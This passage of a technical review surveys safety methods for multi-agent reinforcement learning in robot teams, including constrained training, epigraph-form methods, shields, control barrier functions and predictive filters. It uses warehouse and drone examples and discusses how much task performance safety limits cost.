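Shmueli and Shperberg tested this case in simulated battles of eight units against eight from the video game StarCraft, where the cost is the number of units lost. After 100,000 steps, $\beta$ had risen to 0.54 and the team still lost about two units per battle. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 reduced the losses slightly, to 1.75. With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the agents learned to avoid combat and won no battles. The cost did not fall either, because it also counts surviving units if the enemy survives. The failure to reach zero is weak evidence about warehouses, because winning such a battle without losses may be impossible,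 whereas two carts can normally pass without touching. However, the multiplier in a warehouse would also be one that can only rise.

A multiplier that only rises also makes training unstable, because it scales the part of the policy update that comes from violations. Late in training, a single violation can cause a very large change to the policy.

### The smallest budget that is still safe

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, drop the multiplier. Their method, Def-MARL, starts from a hard constraint. A function $h_i(o_i)$ is positive when robot $i$ is unsafe, for example too close to a teammate, and zero or negative otherwise. The *task loss* $\ell$ is the reward with its sign reversed, so a low loss means good work. The problem is

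$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{k}\ell\big(x^k,\pi(x^k)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i(o_i^k)\le 0\ \text{ for every robot } i \text{ and step } k,$$

where $x^k$ is the state at step $k$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total task loss and $h(\pi)$ the highest value that any $h_i$ reaches during the run. The *epigraph form* of the problem adds one number, $z$, which works as a budget for the task loss:

$$\min_{\pi,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\pi)\le0,\quad J(\pi)\le z.$$

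The answer is the smallest budget that a team can meet without any violation, and the policy that meets it also solves the original problem. The gain comes from splitting the work into two stages:

$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}\le 0.$$

For a given budget, the inner stage finds the policy that minimises the larger of two values, its worst safety value and the amount by which it exceeds the budget. The outer stage looks for the smallest budget at which this minimum is zero or less.

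Suppose a robot can pass a teammate by three routes. The last three columns show $\max\{h,J-z\}$ for three budgets.

| Route | Task loss $J$ | Worst $h$ | $z=11$ | $z=12$ | $z=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Small detour | 12 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Wide detour | 15 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |

With a budget of 11, the inner stage picks the direct route, but its value of 0.2 is above zero, so no safe route fits the budget. With 12, it picks the small detour at exactly zero, which solves the outer stage. With 16, it picks the wide detour, which is safer than necessary. The inner stage therefore trades speed for caution as the budget grows. Because $z$ is only subtracted from the loss, it cannot inflate the policy updates the way a large multiplier does.

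In training, Def-MARL draws starting budgets at random and teaches one network to act under any of them. The budget shrinks as the team spends it, so $z^{k+1}=z^k-\ell(x^k,\pi(x^k))$. A second network learns $V^h_i$, the worst safety value that robot $i$ should expect from its current observation. When the team is running, each robot uses this network to compute

$$z_i=\min\{z' : V^h_i(o_i;\pi(\cdot,z'))\le0\},\qquad z=\max_i z_i.$$

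Robot $i$ searches for the smallest budget at which it expects to stay safe. The budget is a single number, and the search needs only the robot's own observation, including what its neighbours send. Robots in contact should then exchange budgets and adopt the largest, so the robot that needs the largest budget makes all of them more careful. Each robot then chooses its action from its observation and the resulting budget $z$.

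### From simulation to seven drones

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL against fixed-penalty methods and MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks. The baselines were either safe or good at the task, depending on the penalty weight or the starting multiplier, and no single setting did well everywhere. On one task, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Teams with a small penalty left one agent behind, and teams with a large one ignored the goals. Def-MARL covered all three goals with the same settings it used on every other task.

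It did not reach zero violations. On six tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. These agents did not exchange their values of $z_i$, but letting them do so made little difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a team of eight and ran the same policy on larger teams at the same density. With 512 agents, 99.5% stayed safe, so two or three agents became unsafe in an average run.

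The remaining violations come partly from errors in the learned $V^h_i$, and adding a safety margin reduces the violations. On a task where three agents form a line, the largest margin raised the share of agents that stayed safe from 93.4% with no margin to 100%, but it also increased the task loss by about a quarter.

The hardware tests used palm-sized Crazyflie drones. Three drones flew through a narrow corridor from 16 random starting positions and succeeded every time. Seven drones also succeeded every time, from nine random positions. In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without flying too close to it, and they stayed safe in all 16 flights.

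For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also flew the drones with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of how the drones move. When each drone planned for itself, 62.5% of corridor flights succeeded and 44% of target flights stayed safe. Each drone assumed that the others would hold their speed, which they sometimes did not. A central planner kept the target flights safe but left the target out of sight for more than twice as long as Def-MARL did. A flight counted as unsafe if a drone entered a safety radius larger than the drone itself, so not all of these failures were crashes.

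### Decisions at irregular times

Def-MARL assumes that robots act at fixed intervals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, adapt the method to irregular ones. Their version, EPI, also moves the search for the budget into training. Two networks predict the worst future constraint value, $V^{\text{cons}}(x)$, and the total task loss, $V^{\text{ret}}(x)$, and the algorithm sets

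$$z^*=\min\big\{z:\ \max\{V^{\text{cons}}(x),\ V^{\text{ret}}(x)-z\}\le0\big\}.$$

If the predicted future is safe, $z^*$ is the predicted loss. If it is unsafe, no budget satisfies the condition, so the algorithm uses the highest budget it allows, which directs training towards safety. The finished policy does not take $z$ as an input, so the robots do not have to search for its value while they move.

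EPI was tested only in simulation, where it had nearly the lowest task loss and violation rate on every task, ahead of MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and a version of the older epigraph method. The violation rate was a stricter measure than Zhang and colleagues' share of safe agents, because a single violation by any agent counted against the whole run. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agents' movements, weak disturbances had little effect, but stronger ones made the policies unstable and sometimes caused them to fail. Def-MARL's theory does not cover disturbances or communication delays either, although a robot working in rubble will face both.

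### Disturbed observations

Faulty observations can cause trained robots to violate safety constraints even when the robots move exactly as commanded. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four constrained training methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in simulated walking, object handling and driving. They made small changes to what some of the agents observed, chosen to increase the safety cost, and compared the effect with that of random noise of the same maximum size.

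On an object-handling task with six agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian normally had a safety cost of zero. Deliberate changes to three agents' observations raised it to 21.4, while random noise left it at zero. The task reward did not fall, so an operator who watched only throughput would not have noticed the increase. The policy would also have passed a safety test that used ordinary sensor noise.

Random noise in the observations raised MACPO's cost almost as much as deliberate changes did. The cost was 66.1 with clean observations, 128.8 with random noise and 129.8 with deliberate changes. For a rescue team, the result with random noise may matter most, since dust and poor light disturb sensors even without an attacker.

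The deliberate changes represent a worst case because they require full access to the trained policy, which an outsider would rarely have. Zhu and colleagues suggest that operators compare predicted and observed safety costs while the robots are working, and that developers train policies on disturbed observations.

### When the cost itself is wrong

All of these methods depend on a cost that counts the right events. Somebody normally has to program that cost, and warehouse rules change often. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, derive it from written rules instead. They also built LaMaSafe, test tasks in which agents must follow such rules. Their method, SMALL, performed the tasks about as well as strong baselines, with significantly fewer violations. They state that it gives no formal safety guarantees.

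An earlier version, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), describes the calculation. A language model first shortens the rule. Another model converts the rule, and a text description of each agent's surroundings, into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A language model also answers whether agent $i$ has broken the rule, with $v^i_t=1$ for yes and 0 for no. The predicted cost is

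$$\hat c^{\,i}_t=v^i_t\cdot\text{sim}(E_l,E^i_{o,t}),$$

where $E_l$ and $E^i_{o,t}$ are the two lists and "sim" measures their similarity. Training then uses this cost with a Lagrange multiplier in the usual way.

A wrong "no" sets the cost to zero, however serious the violation. Shmueli and Shperberg give a small example. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, but the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both. The unsafe action then scores $1-\beta\times0=1$ in training, higher than the safe action for every value of $\beta$. In CA-MAMBA, the measured cost would keep raising $\beta$ forever without effect, but a developer could notice the rise. SMALL uses no measured cost, so $\beta$ would not move and the training record would show no violations.

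Random misses do less harm than consistent ones. If the language model overlooks one violation in ten at random, every unsafe action still carries 90% of its penalty on average. But if it always overlooks robots that cut behind a pallet, that shortcut carries no penalty, and the better the optimiser, the more reliably it will find and use it.

### Zero failures in *n* runs

Suppose the cost is right and a trained team completes $n$ test runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

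$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For the 16 corridor flights with three drones, the upper bound on the failure rate is 19% by the approximation and 17% by the exact formula. The flights are therefore compatible with a policy that fails one time in six. For the nine flights with seven drones, the exact bound is 28%. Pooling all 41 flights lowers it to 7%, but only if the three set-ups share the same failure rate, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 3,000 flights without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

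It is also easy to overstate the number of independent tests. A thousand steps of one run do not count as a thousand tests, because a robot that starts in an easy position tends to stay in one. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Three thousand clean runs in one warehouse layout do not bound the violation rate in another, and the runs with random noise in Zhu and colleagues' study did not show how vulnerable MAPPO-Lagrangian was to deliberately chosen disturbances.

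A proof of zero violations would have to cover every state the team could reach, including those no run has visited. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee safety in theory if training finds the exact value function and the best policy, but neural networks only approximate both. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that if a team cannot tolerate a single violation, it also needs a shield to check each action before the robots carry it out.

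## How are unsafe joint actions blocked at run time?

A shield or similar filter between the policy and the motors passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. Engineers build it from a formal specification, a control barrier function, or a short plan that ends somewhere safe. Each approach can enforce a hard constraint on a policy whose training limited violations only on average. With more than two robots, however, there may be no action that satisfies every constraint.

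### Shields built from a specification

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields to teams that learn. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. "The robots never collide" becomes $\Box\neg\,\text{collision}$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The designer also supplies a coarse model of how joint actions change the situation. For two robots in a corridor of six cells, the model records only the distance between them and how each pair of moves changes it.

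A program combines the rule and the model into a game against the environment and solves it. One way to solve it is to start with every state that satisfies the rule, delete those from which no joint action is certain to lead to another remaining state, and repeat until there are none left to delete. Suppose two carts need two free cells to stop. If they are rolling towards each other with one cell between them, they have not yet collided but can no longer avoid it, so the program deletes that state. It then deletes any state that inevitably leads there. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield allows any joint action that keeps the team inside it.

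When a joint action would leave the region, the shield changes as few robots' actions as possible. If one robot in the corridor chooses to stay and the other chooses to move into the first robot's cell, the shield makes the second robot stay too. It also gives the second robot a small penalty so that it learns to avoid that choice.

On four small maps with two robots, this central shield prevented every collision, and on three of them the robots also reached their targets in fewer steps than without it. But ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps. Two robots on 100 cells have about 10,000 joint positions, and four have about 100 million.

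They divided the shield by area. Each small shield covers a block of cells and whichever robots are in it. To cross a border, a robot requests to leave one shield and join the next, and it waits unless both requests are granted. Robots took 4% to 17% more steps than with the central shield, but the method worked for larger teams. In two tasks where four simulated agents crossed paths, there were 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes of training without shields, and none with them.

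A team can also divide a shield so that each robot has its own list of permitted actions. Every combination of permitted actions must then be safe, which is sometimes impossible. Adalat and colleagues show this in a simulated warehouse queue, where an empty robot must not stay in the way of one carrying a requested shelf. In some states, the two robots have to choose matching moves. Every action open to the empty robot is unsafe with at least one of the other robot's moves, so its list has no actions and an ordinary divided shield does not exist.

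Their remedy is to give robots explicit obligations, such as robot B's duty to wait at the crossing. In another test, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third passes through, and the third must always have a way back until it reaches its goal. Its shield can let it enter a doorway only if the other two are obliged to stay on their plates, because otherwise they could step off at any moment and cut off its way back.

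In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) put the robots in a fixed order and let each rely only on the obligations of those before it. Adalat and colleagues let obligations depend on each other in a circle and check the whole set at once, by the same kind of elimination. In their largest tests, they considered up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390. During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified sets and favours those that earn the most reward. Where ordinary divided shields were possible, the obligations earned more reward than those shields and nearly as much as a central shield.

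All these shields need a finite model that includes every possible way to break the rule. A warehouse grid nearly meets this requirement. For disaster search, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building a coarse model from satellite images. This may work for open ground, but satellite images cannot show the inside of a collapsed building.

### Control barrier functions

Robots on a real floor choose speeds and directions from a continuous range, which is where control barrier functions are more useful. A control barrier function $B(s)$ is zero or positive when the state $s$ is safe. The filter permits an action $a$ only if

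$$\dot B(s,a)+\kappa B(s)\ge 0.$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that action, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. $B$ may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose robots A and B approach head-on, must stay at least 1 m apart, and have a rate constant of 2 per second. With $D$ as the distance between them, the barrier function is $D-1$, and the inequality becomes

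$$u_A+u_B\le 2(D-1),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are their speeds towards each other. At 1.5 m, they may close at 1 m/s. At 1.1 m, they may close at only 0.2 m/s. If they always use the full allowance, they are 1.07 m apart one second after the 1.5 m mark, and they never quite reach 1 m.

The inequality limits the sum of the speeds but does not determine which robot slows down. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, let both robots solve the same small optimisation, which finds the safe pair of actions nearest to what their policies proposed:

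$$\min_{u_A,u_B}\ (u_A-\hat u_A)^2+(u_B-\hat u_B)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_A+u_B\le 2(D-1).$$

Robots A and B propose speeds $\hat u_A$ and $\hat u_B$. If the sum is too high, each robot reduces its own speed by half of the excess, so it needs to know the speed the other proposed.

A robot without that information can take half of the allowance and leave the rest to the other robot. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for drones. If the other robot might not cooperate at all, the filter has to assume that robot will take the worst possible action. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) takes this approach and proves that the whole team is safe if at least one robot can satisfy its own worst-case condition.

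The table compares the three rules when A proposes 0.9 m/s, B proposes 0.3 m/s, and neither can exceed 1 m/s. Negative speeds mean reversing.

| Rule | Speeds at 1.5 m (A, B) | Speeds at 1.1 m (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimisation | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| Half of the allowance each | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Worst case | 0, 0 | −0.8, −0.8 |

The joint optimisation uses the whole allowance, but at 1.1 m it makes B reverse so that A can keep advancing. Equal shares leave 0.2 m/s unused at 1.5 m, because B does not need its full half. Under the worst-case rule, both robots stop at 1.5 m. None of the rules determines which robot goes first, so the robots can still deadlock in a narrow aisle.

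The example also assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that each can brake at no more than 0.4 m/s². From a closing speed of 1 m/s, the pair needs 0.625 m to stop, so if they are 1.5 m apart, the gap will shrink to 0.875 m even if both brake as hard as they can. They are already unsafe, although $D-1$ is still positive. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the closest distance that two robots would reach if both did everything possible to stay apart, and subtract the required gap. For a simulated air taxi, this calculation was done before any flight and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

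### Filters that keep a way out

A predictive filter does not need a barrier function worked out in advance, because it plans ahead while the robots move. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the idea, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes the calculation. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

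$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-\hat u\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in\mathcal X,\quad u_k\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S.$$

The first action, $u_0$, should be as close as possible to the policy's proposal $\hat u$. The function $f$ is the motion model, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the allowed states and actions. The last state must lie in $\mathcal S$, a *terminal safe set*. Brunke and colleagues require a known controller that can keep the robot safe once it is in this set. For a cart, that could mean standing still in a free spot.

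Suppose a cart travels at 1 m/s, needs 1 m to stop, and chooses an action every half-second. A pallet blocks the aisle 2 m ahead. The filter accepts a first step forward, which leaves 1.5 m, and a second, which leaves exactly the 1 m needed to stop. A third step would leave only 0.5 m, so the filter rejects it and follows the rest of the last accepted plan, which is to brake. Every accepted action comes with a complete fallback plan, so the filter always has one to use if the cart moves as predicted.

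In a team, the robots' backup plans must also not conflict, since a parked cart is safe only if no other robot's plan runs through that spot. *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2019) coordinates these plans with distributed model predictive control. Its safety filter accepts a learned action only if the team can update its backup plans to start with that action and still end in a safe set.

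A disturbance can push the team into a state from which no plan satisfies all the constraints, so the optimisation has no solution. Designers often respond by allowing violations at a penalty, but the robots may then stay unsafe indefinitely. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, add a guarantee of recovery. Their method first calculates the smallest total violation the team can achieve over the planning period. It then finds actions that cause no more violation than this and are as close as possible to the proposed ones.

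The team's total violation score must fall, but one robot's score may rise. For example, if three carts are in a row and the second is too close to the first, their scores might be 0, 0.4 and 0. The second cart backs up and crowds the third, which changes the scores to 0, 0.2 and 0.1. After the third cart also backs up, all three scores are zero. A rule that no cart may become less safe would have prevented this recovery.

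The method also handles robots joining or leaving the team during operation, which can make existing filters fail. Ohnemus and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a platoon of miniature race cars. Recovery is a weaker guarantee than a hard constraint, because the robots may violate their limits on the way back to safety. Such violations may be acceptable for following distances, but not if they mean contact with a person.

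### When no action is allowed

Limits that work for each pair of robots can contradict each other in a group. For example, robot B might be in an aisle with A 1.1 m ahead and C 1.1 m behind, either of which might advance towards it at 1 m/s. The worst-case rule requires B to back away from A at 0.8 m/s and also to move away from C, and therefore towards A, at 0.8 m/s, so no speed satisfies both limits.

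Cooperation solves this example because all three robots can stand still, but it is not enough for vehicles that cannot stop quickly. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis, which must keep flying forward. Each pair started in a state from which the two could have avoided each other. Although all three tried to avoid a collision, they still came closer than the safety distance. Researchers call such a starting state a *leaky corner*. Finding all leaky corners would require a separate calculation for every possible group, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

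Crowding makes conflicts more likely. Zhong and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of drones, while the number of controls grows linearly. With three controls each, seven drones have 21 pairs and 21 controls, while 150 drones have 11,175 pairs and only 450 controls.

### Layered safety

Choi and colleagues deal with leaky corners by training the policy to stay out of them and using the filter for the remaining encounters. They first compute a *conflict range*, the distance beyond which a robot can avoid a neighbour however that neighbour moves. If only one neighbour is inside the range, the two robots can coordinate while the others keep clear, but two or more neighbours may create conflicting limits.

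During training, a robot receives a penalty only when more than one neighbour is inside the range, and only for those that are approaching. Allowing one close neighbour without a penalty keeps the robots from learning to avoid each other more than they need to. At run time, each robot finds the neighbour with the lowest barrier value and applies the filter to that pair alone.

For Crazyflie drones, the safety distance was 0.5 m and the conflict range was 1 m. The policy was trained with four simulated drones and then flew eight, which had to swap between two lines. In 25 runs, the drones never came closer than the safety distance. They were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with a learned barrier function and in 8.8% with a standard hand-designed one. Twenty-five runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of one run in nine.

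The air-taxi simulations were harder, and the layered method did not prevent every violation. Where eight routes merged into one, taxis were too close in 0.021% of the data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without the filter or the penalty. The layered method also cut the average trip from 676 to 451 seconds. Where two routes crossed, trips again took about a third less time, but taxis were too close almost as often, in 0.056% of the data compared with 0.058%.

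In a hardware test, three drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered policy and in 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint, so that drone missed the waypoint and had to go round again.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only pairs of robots. If robot A focuses on robot B, B's response to A may interfere with how B must respond to robot C. The method also works only in two dimensions so far.

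### Manifolds, learned corrections and crowded airspace

A barrier filter has to solve an optimisation at every step, which slows down training. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* replaces it with a direct formula. A learned policy gives each robot a short-range target every eight steps, and a fixed controller steers towards it. For each limit $h(s)\le0$, the controller adds a *slack variable* $\mu$, which measures the room to spare, so that

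$$h(s)+\mu=0,\qquad \mu\ge0.$$

In the head-on example, $\mu$ would be 0.5 m at a distance of 1.5 m. The states and slack values that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and every point on it is safe. The controller removes any part of the proposed movement that would leave the surface, and steers back after small deviations. The slack can change only slowly when it is near zero, much like $B$ in the barrier inequality. Training took an estimated 9.4 hours, compared with 136.8 hours for a barrier filter.

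The proof guarantees a hard constraint for every robot in continuous time. It assumes that all robots start in a safe state, know their neighbours' positions and speeds, and have motors strong enough to carry out the correction. It also assumes that a robot moving in two dimensions is at the safety limit with at most two neighbours or obstacles at once.

In simulation, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. The rest became unsafe because the software works in discrete steps, accounts for only the three nearest neighbours or obstacles, estimates their states imperfectly, and sometimes has too many limits to satisfy at once. Def-MARL, which has no filter, kept about one percentage point fewer agents safe on broadly similar tasks, so the method with the proof was only modestly safer in practice. However, its policies trained with three agents stayed almost completely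 safe with up to 21.

The learned targets mainly helped agents complete their tasks. When agents had to cover a set of goals, the controller alone kept 97.6% of the agents safe, but only 49% succeeded, compared with 87% when learned targets were added.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the optimisation at run time by training a neural network to imitate it. They first train an ordinary policy and freeze it. The network then adds a correction to each action, which is close to zero except near danger. They describe the result as "zero-violation" safety, but their method's violation rate was 3.3%, compared with 31% for the uncorrected policy and 2.3% for MACPO. MACPO's arrival rate was lower, at 73% compared with 83% for their method. A network that only approximates a safe filter cannot provide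 the filter's safety guarantee, so this method belongs with constrained training rather than with hard constraints.

Zhong and colleagues instead try to keep a safe action available. They prove that the pairwise limits cannot contradict each other if each drone's neighbours all lie in one octant of the space around it, because the drone can then move away from all of them at once. A drone in the middle of a swarm cannot meet this condition, so the filter encourages the condition but does not enforce it. The proof also ignores limits on acceleration and turning.

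Zhong and colleagues simulated two groups of 75 drones flying at each other. With their method, 95.6% of drones reached their destinations without a collision, compared with about 89% for two other barrier methods, but six or seven of the 150 drones still failed. The optimisation had no feasible solution in an average of 164 control steps per drone, compared with 215 and 219 for the other methods. When drones on two concentric circles flew through each other, all of them arrived safely, even though each had about 70 infeasible steps. An infeasible step therefore does not necessarily cause a collision, but safety is not guaranteed during it. The team also flew groups of four, six and eight real drones without a collision.

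### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees depend on a correct motion model. Ohnemus and colleagues assume a perfect one, although small, bounded errors should cause only bounded violations. For example, a cart that has worn brakes or is on a wet floor needs more room to stop than its filter allows for.

Positions must also be accurate. If the sensors overestimate the distance between the head-on robots by 0.1 m, the filter can let them get as close as 0.9 m. Designers can correct for this by requiring a gap of 1.1 m, but only if they know the largest possible error. Choi's and Zhong's drones got their positions from motion-capture cameras, which a disaster site does not have.

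The filter can keep robots apart only if it receives information in time. At 1.5 m, the head-on filter permits a closing speed of 1 m/s. If the next correction comes 0.6 seconds later, the robots are too close, at 0.9 m apart. With a rate constant of 2 per second, the longest safe interval between corrections is 0.5 seconds. A higher constant allows faster approaches but requires more frequent updates. Zhong and colleagues tested delays of 1 to 5 seconds with 150 drones. In two of their three scenarios, success fell only from about 96% to just above 92%. It dropped much further in the third, where drones flew straight at each other with little time to react.

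Finally, other robots must comply. If robot A takes half of the allowance at 1.1 m, it advances at 0.1 m/s and relies on B to advance no faster. A faulty B that drives at 1 m/s breaks the limit at once. People have no filter, so robots near them need the worst-case rule, with a realistic top speed for a person. This rule requires much more space and is the most likely to leave a robot between two others with no permitted action.

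### Training with the filter on

A policy trained without the filter can learn actions that the filter later blocks, as the drone that missed its waypoint shows. Choi and colleagues tested nine ways of training in simulation, and policies trained with the filter did better on every measure than matching policies trained without it. With six drones, the average number of waypoints reached, out of 3, rose from 2.11 to 2.33 when the filter was on for the second half of training. Adding the penalty for crowding raised the average to 2.42.

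The filter stayed off for the first half of training so that it would not suppress exploration. It was then switched on with a safety distance of zero, which increased gradually. This schedule is suitable only for a simulator, because real robots would collide while the filter was off.

Robots that learn on a real floor need the filter from the start of training. Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, used a predictive filter throughout training and operation. They report no collisions in simulation or on real robots, and the policy learned faster with the filter than without it. With the filter, the robots could also run safely on a policy from early in training.

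However, a policy may come to rely on the filter. If the filter replaces every dangerous action with a safe one and the reward does not change, training does not discourage the policy from proposing dangerous actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues discourage them by penalising each correction. The penalty also makes the policy less dangerous if the filter fails or has no safe action left, as can happen in a crowded aisle.

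## How much task performance do constraints cost?

A safety limit costs a team the extra reward it could have earned by exceeding the limit. The size of that loss depends on the task and on how tight the limit already is, so it is best drawn as a curve. For each cost limit $d$, let $R^*(d)$ be the highest reward that any joint policy can earn within the limit:

$$R^*(d)=\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

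The slope of this *trade-off curve* is the reward gained by allowing slightly more cost. Under standard conditions, it equals the Lagrange multiplier of the best policy:

$$\frac{dR^*}{dd}=\lambda^*.$$

*CLAUSE* (2025) states this result for software agents that answer questions under limits on computing time, and calls the multiplier a *shadow price*.

Suppose a warehouse fleet that drives at $v$ metres per second completes $100v$ tasks and has $4v^2$ near misses per hour. A limit of $d$ near misses per hour allows a speed of up to $\sqrt d/2$, so the fleet can complete at most $R^*(d)=50\sqrt d$ tasks per hour. Tightening the limit slightly loses about $25/\sqrt d$ tasks for each near miss avoided.

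| Near misses allowed per hour | Speed (m/s) | Tasks per hour | Price (tasks per near miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 | 50 |

The rate of tasks lost per near miss prevented holds only for small changes in the limit. Tightening the limit from 4 near misses to 1 reduces the number of tasks completed by 50, or about 16.7 per near miss, because the rate rises from 12.5 to 25 as the limit tightens.

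Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured such curves for single simulated robots on eight tasks. They trained policies with 25 fixed weights on cost, from 0.1 to 10, and plotted reward against cost. The curves differed greatly between tasks. With an automatically adjusted multiplier, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the reward by 71% in a task of driving to goals but did not reduce it in a circling task. A single figure for the effect of a safety constraint on reward, such as the share of reward that MAPPO-Lagrangian kept in Ji and colleagues' tests, is therefore one point on a curve and gives little information about performance under other limits.

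The measured curves also show only the policies that training found. The curve for a hopping robot flattened and then became steep again at high costs. A true trade-off curve cannot do that, because the robot could use a cautious policy on some runs and a fast one on others, and get the average of their results. Better policies than the measured ones probably exist in that part of the curve.

### Margins for the worst case

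Robot teams often lose more task performance than their safety limits require, partly because designers set safety margins for the worst conditions and apply them all the time.

Suppose near misses are four times as common on a wet floor, at $16v^2$ per hour. If the fleet drives at the same speed on wet and dry floors, it must keep to 0.5 m/s to stay within a limit of 4 near misses per hour. On a dry floor, it then has one near miss and completes 50 tasks per hour, although it could complete 100 within the limit. If the floor is wet 10% of the time and the carts can detect this and adjust their speed, they can average 95 tasks per hour and meet the limit in both conditions.

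Margins also take up floor space. *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance* (Dergachev and Yakovlev, 2021) simulated robots with a radius of 0.3 grid cells, but the collision-avoidance software treated the radius as 0.49. Two robots fit side by side in an aisle 1.2 cells wide, but with the margin they need 1.96 cells, which makes many two-way aisles one-way. The simulated robots knew their positions exactly, whereas real ones would need some of that margin for sensor errors.

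### Dividing a shared limit

A team can also lose reward by dividing a shared limit badly. Suppose two carts, one in an open aisle and one in a crowded aisle, may have a combined five near misses per hour. Each completes $100v$ tasks per hour at speed $v$, but the first has $4v^2$ near misses per hour and the second has $16v^2$.

| Near misses: open aisle, crowded aisle | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|
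| 1, 4 | 100 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 118.6 |
| 4, 1 | 125 |

At the best division, allowing either cart one more near miss would let it complete 12.5 more tasks. Dividing the near misses equally reduces the number of completed tasks by only 5%. A single multiplier finds the best division here because each cart causes its own near misses and the team's total is the sum of the tasks each cart completes.

Division is harder when the robots' actions interact. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, describe two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Equal penalties can leave both waiting, although the team would lose less if the empty robot gave way. Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier $\lambda$ for a team of $N$ robots but gives robot $i$ a share $\rho_i$ of the penalty:

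$$r_i-N\lambda\rho_i c,\qquad \sum_i\rho_i=1.$$

To choose the shares, the algorithm copies the current state of training, trains each copy for a few updates, and measures the total reward. It then adjusts the shares in the direction that should raise that total, discards the copies, and resumes the real training.

With four simulated cars, LiRA earned 29% more total reward than equal shares did. Safety events fell from 1.017 to 0.890 per thousand steps, below the limit of 1. The size of the reward gain is uncertain because rewards varied widely between the six training runs. The shares are also the same in every situation, so they cannot change when the urgent package moves from one robot to the other.

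Zheng and colleagues' algorithm penalises each agent in proportion to how strongly its action affected the team's worst violation. They tested it on a simulated road network in which six outer districts control how many vehicles enter a shared centre. The team kept 71.4% of the throughput of an unconstrained team, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three methods reduced violations to about the same level, so about half of the throughput lost with MAPPO-Lagrangian was avoidable.

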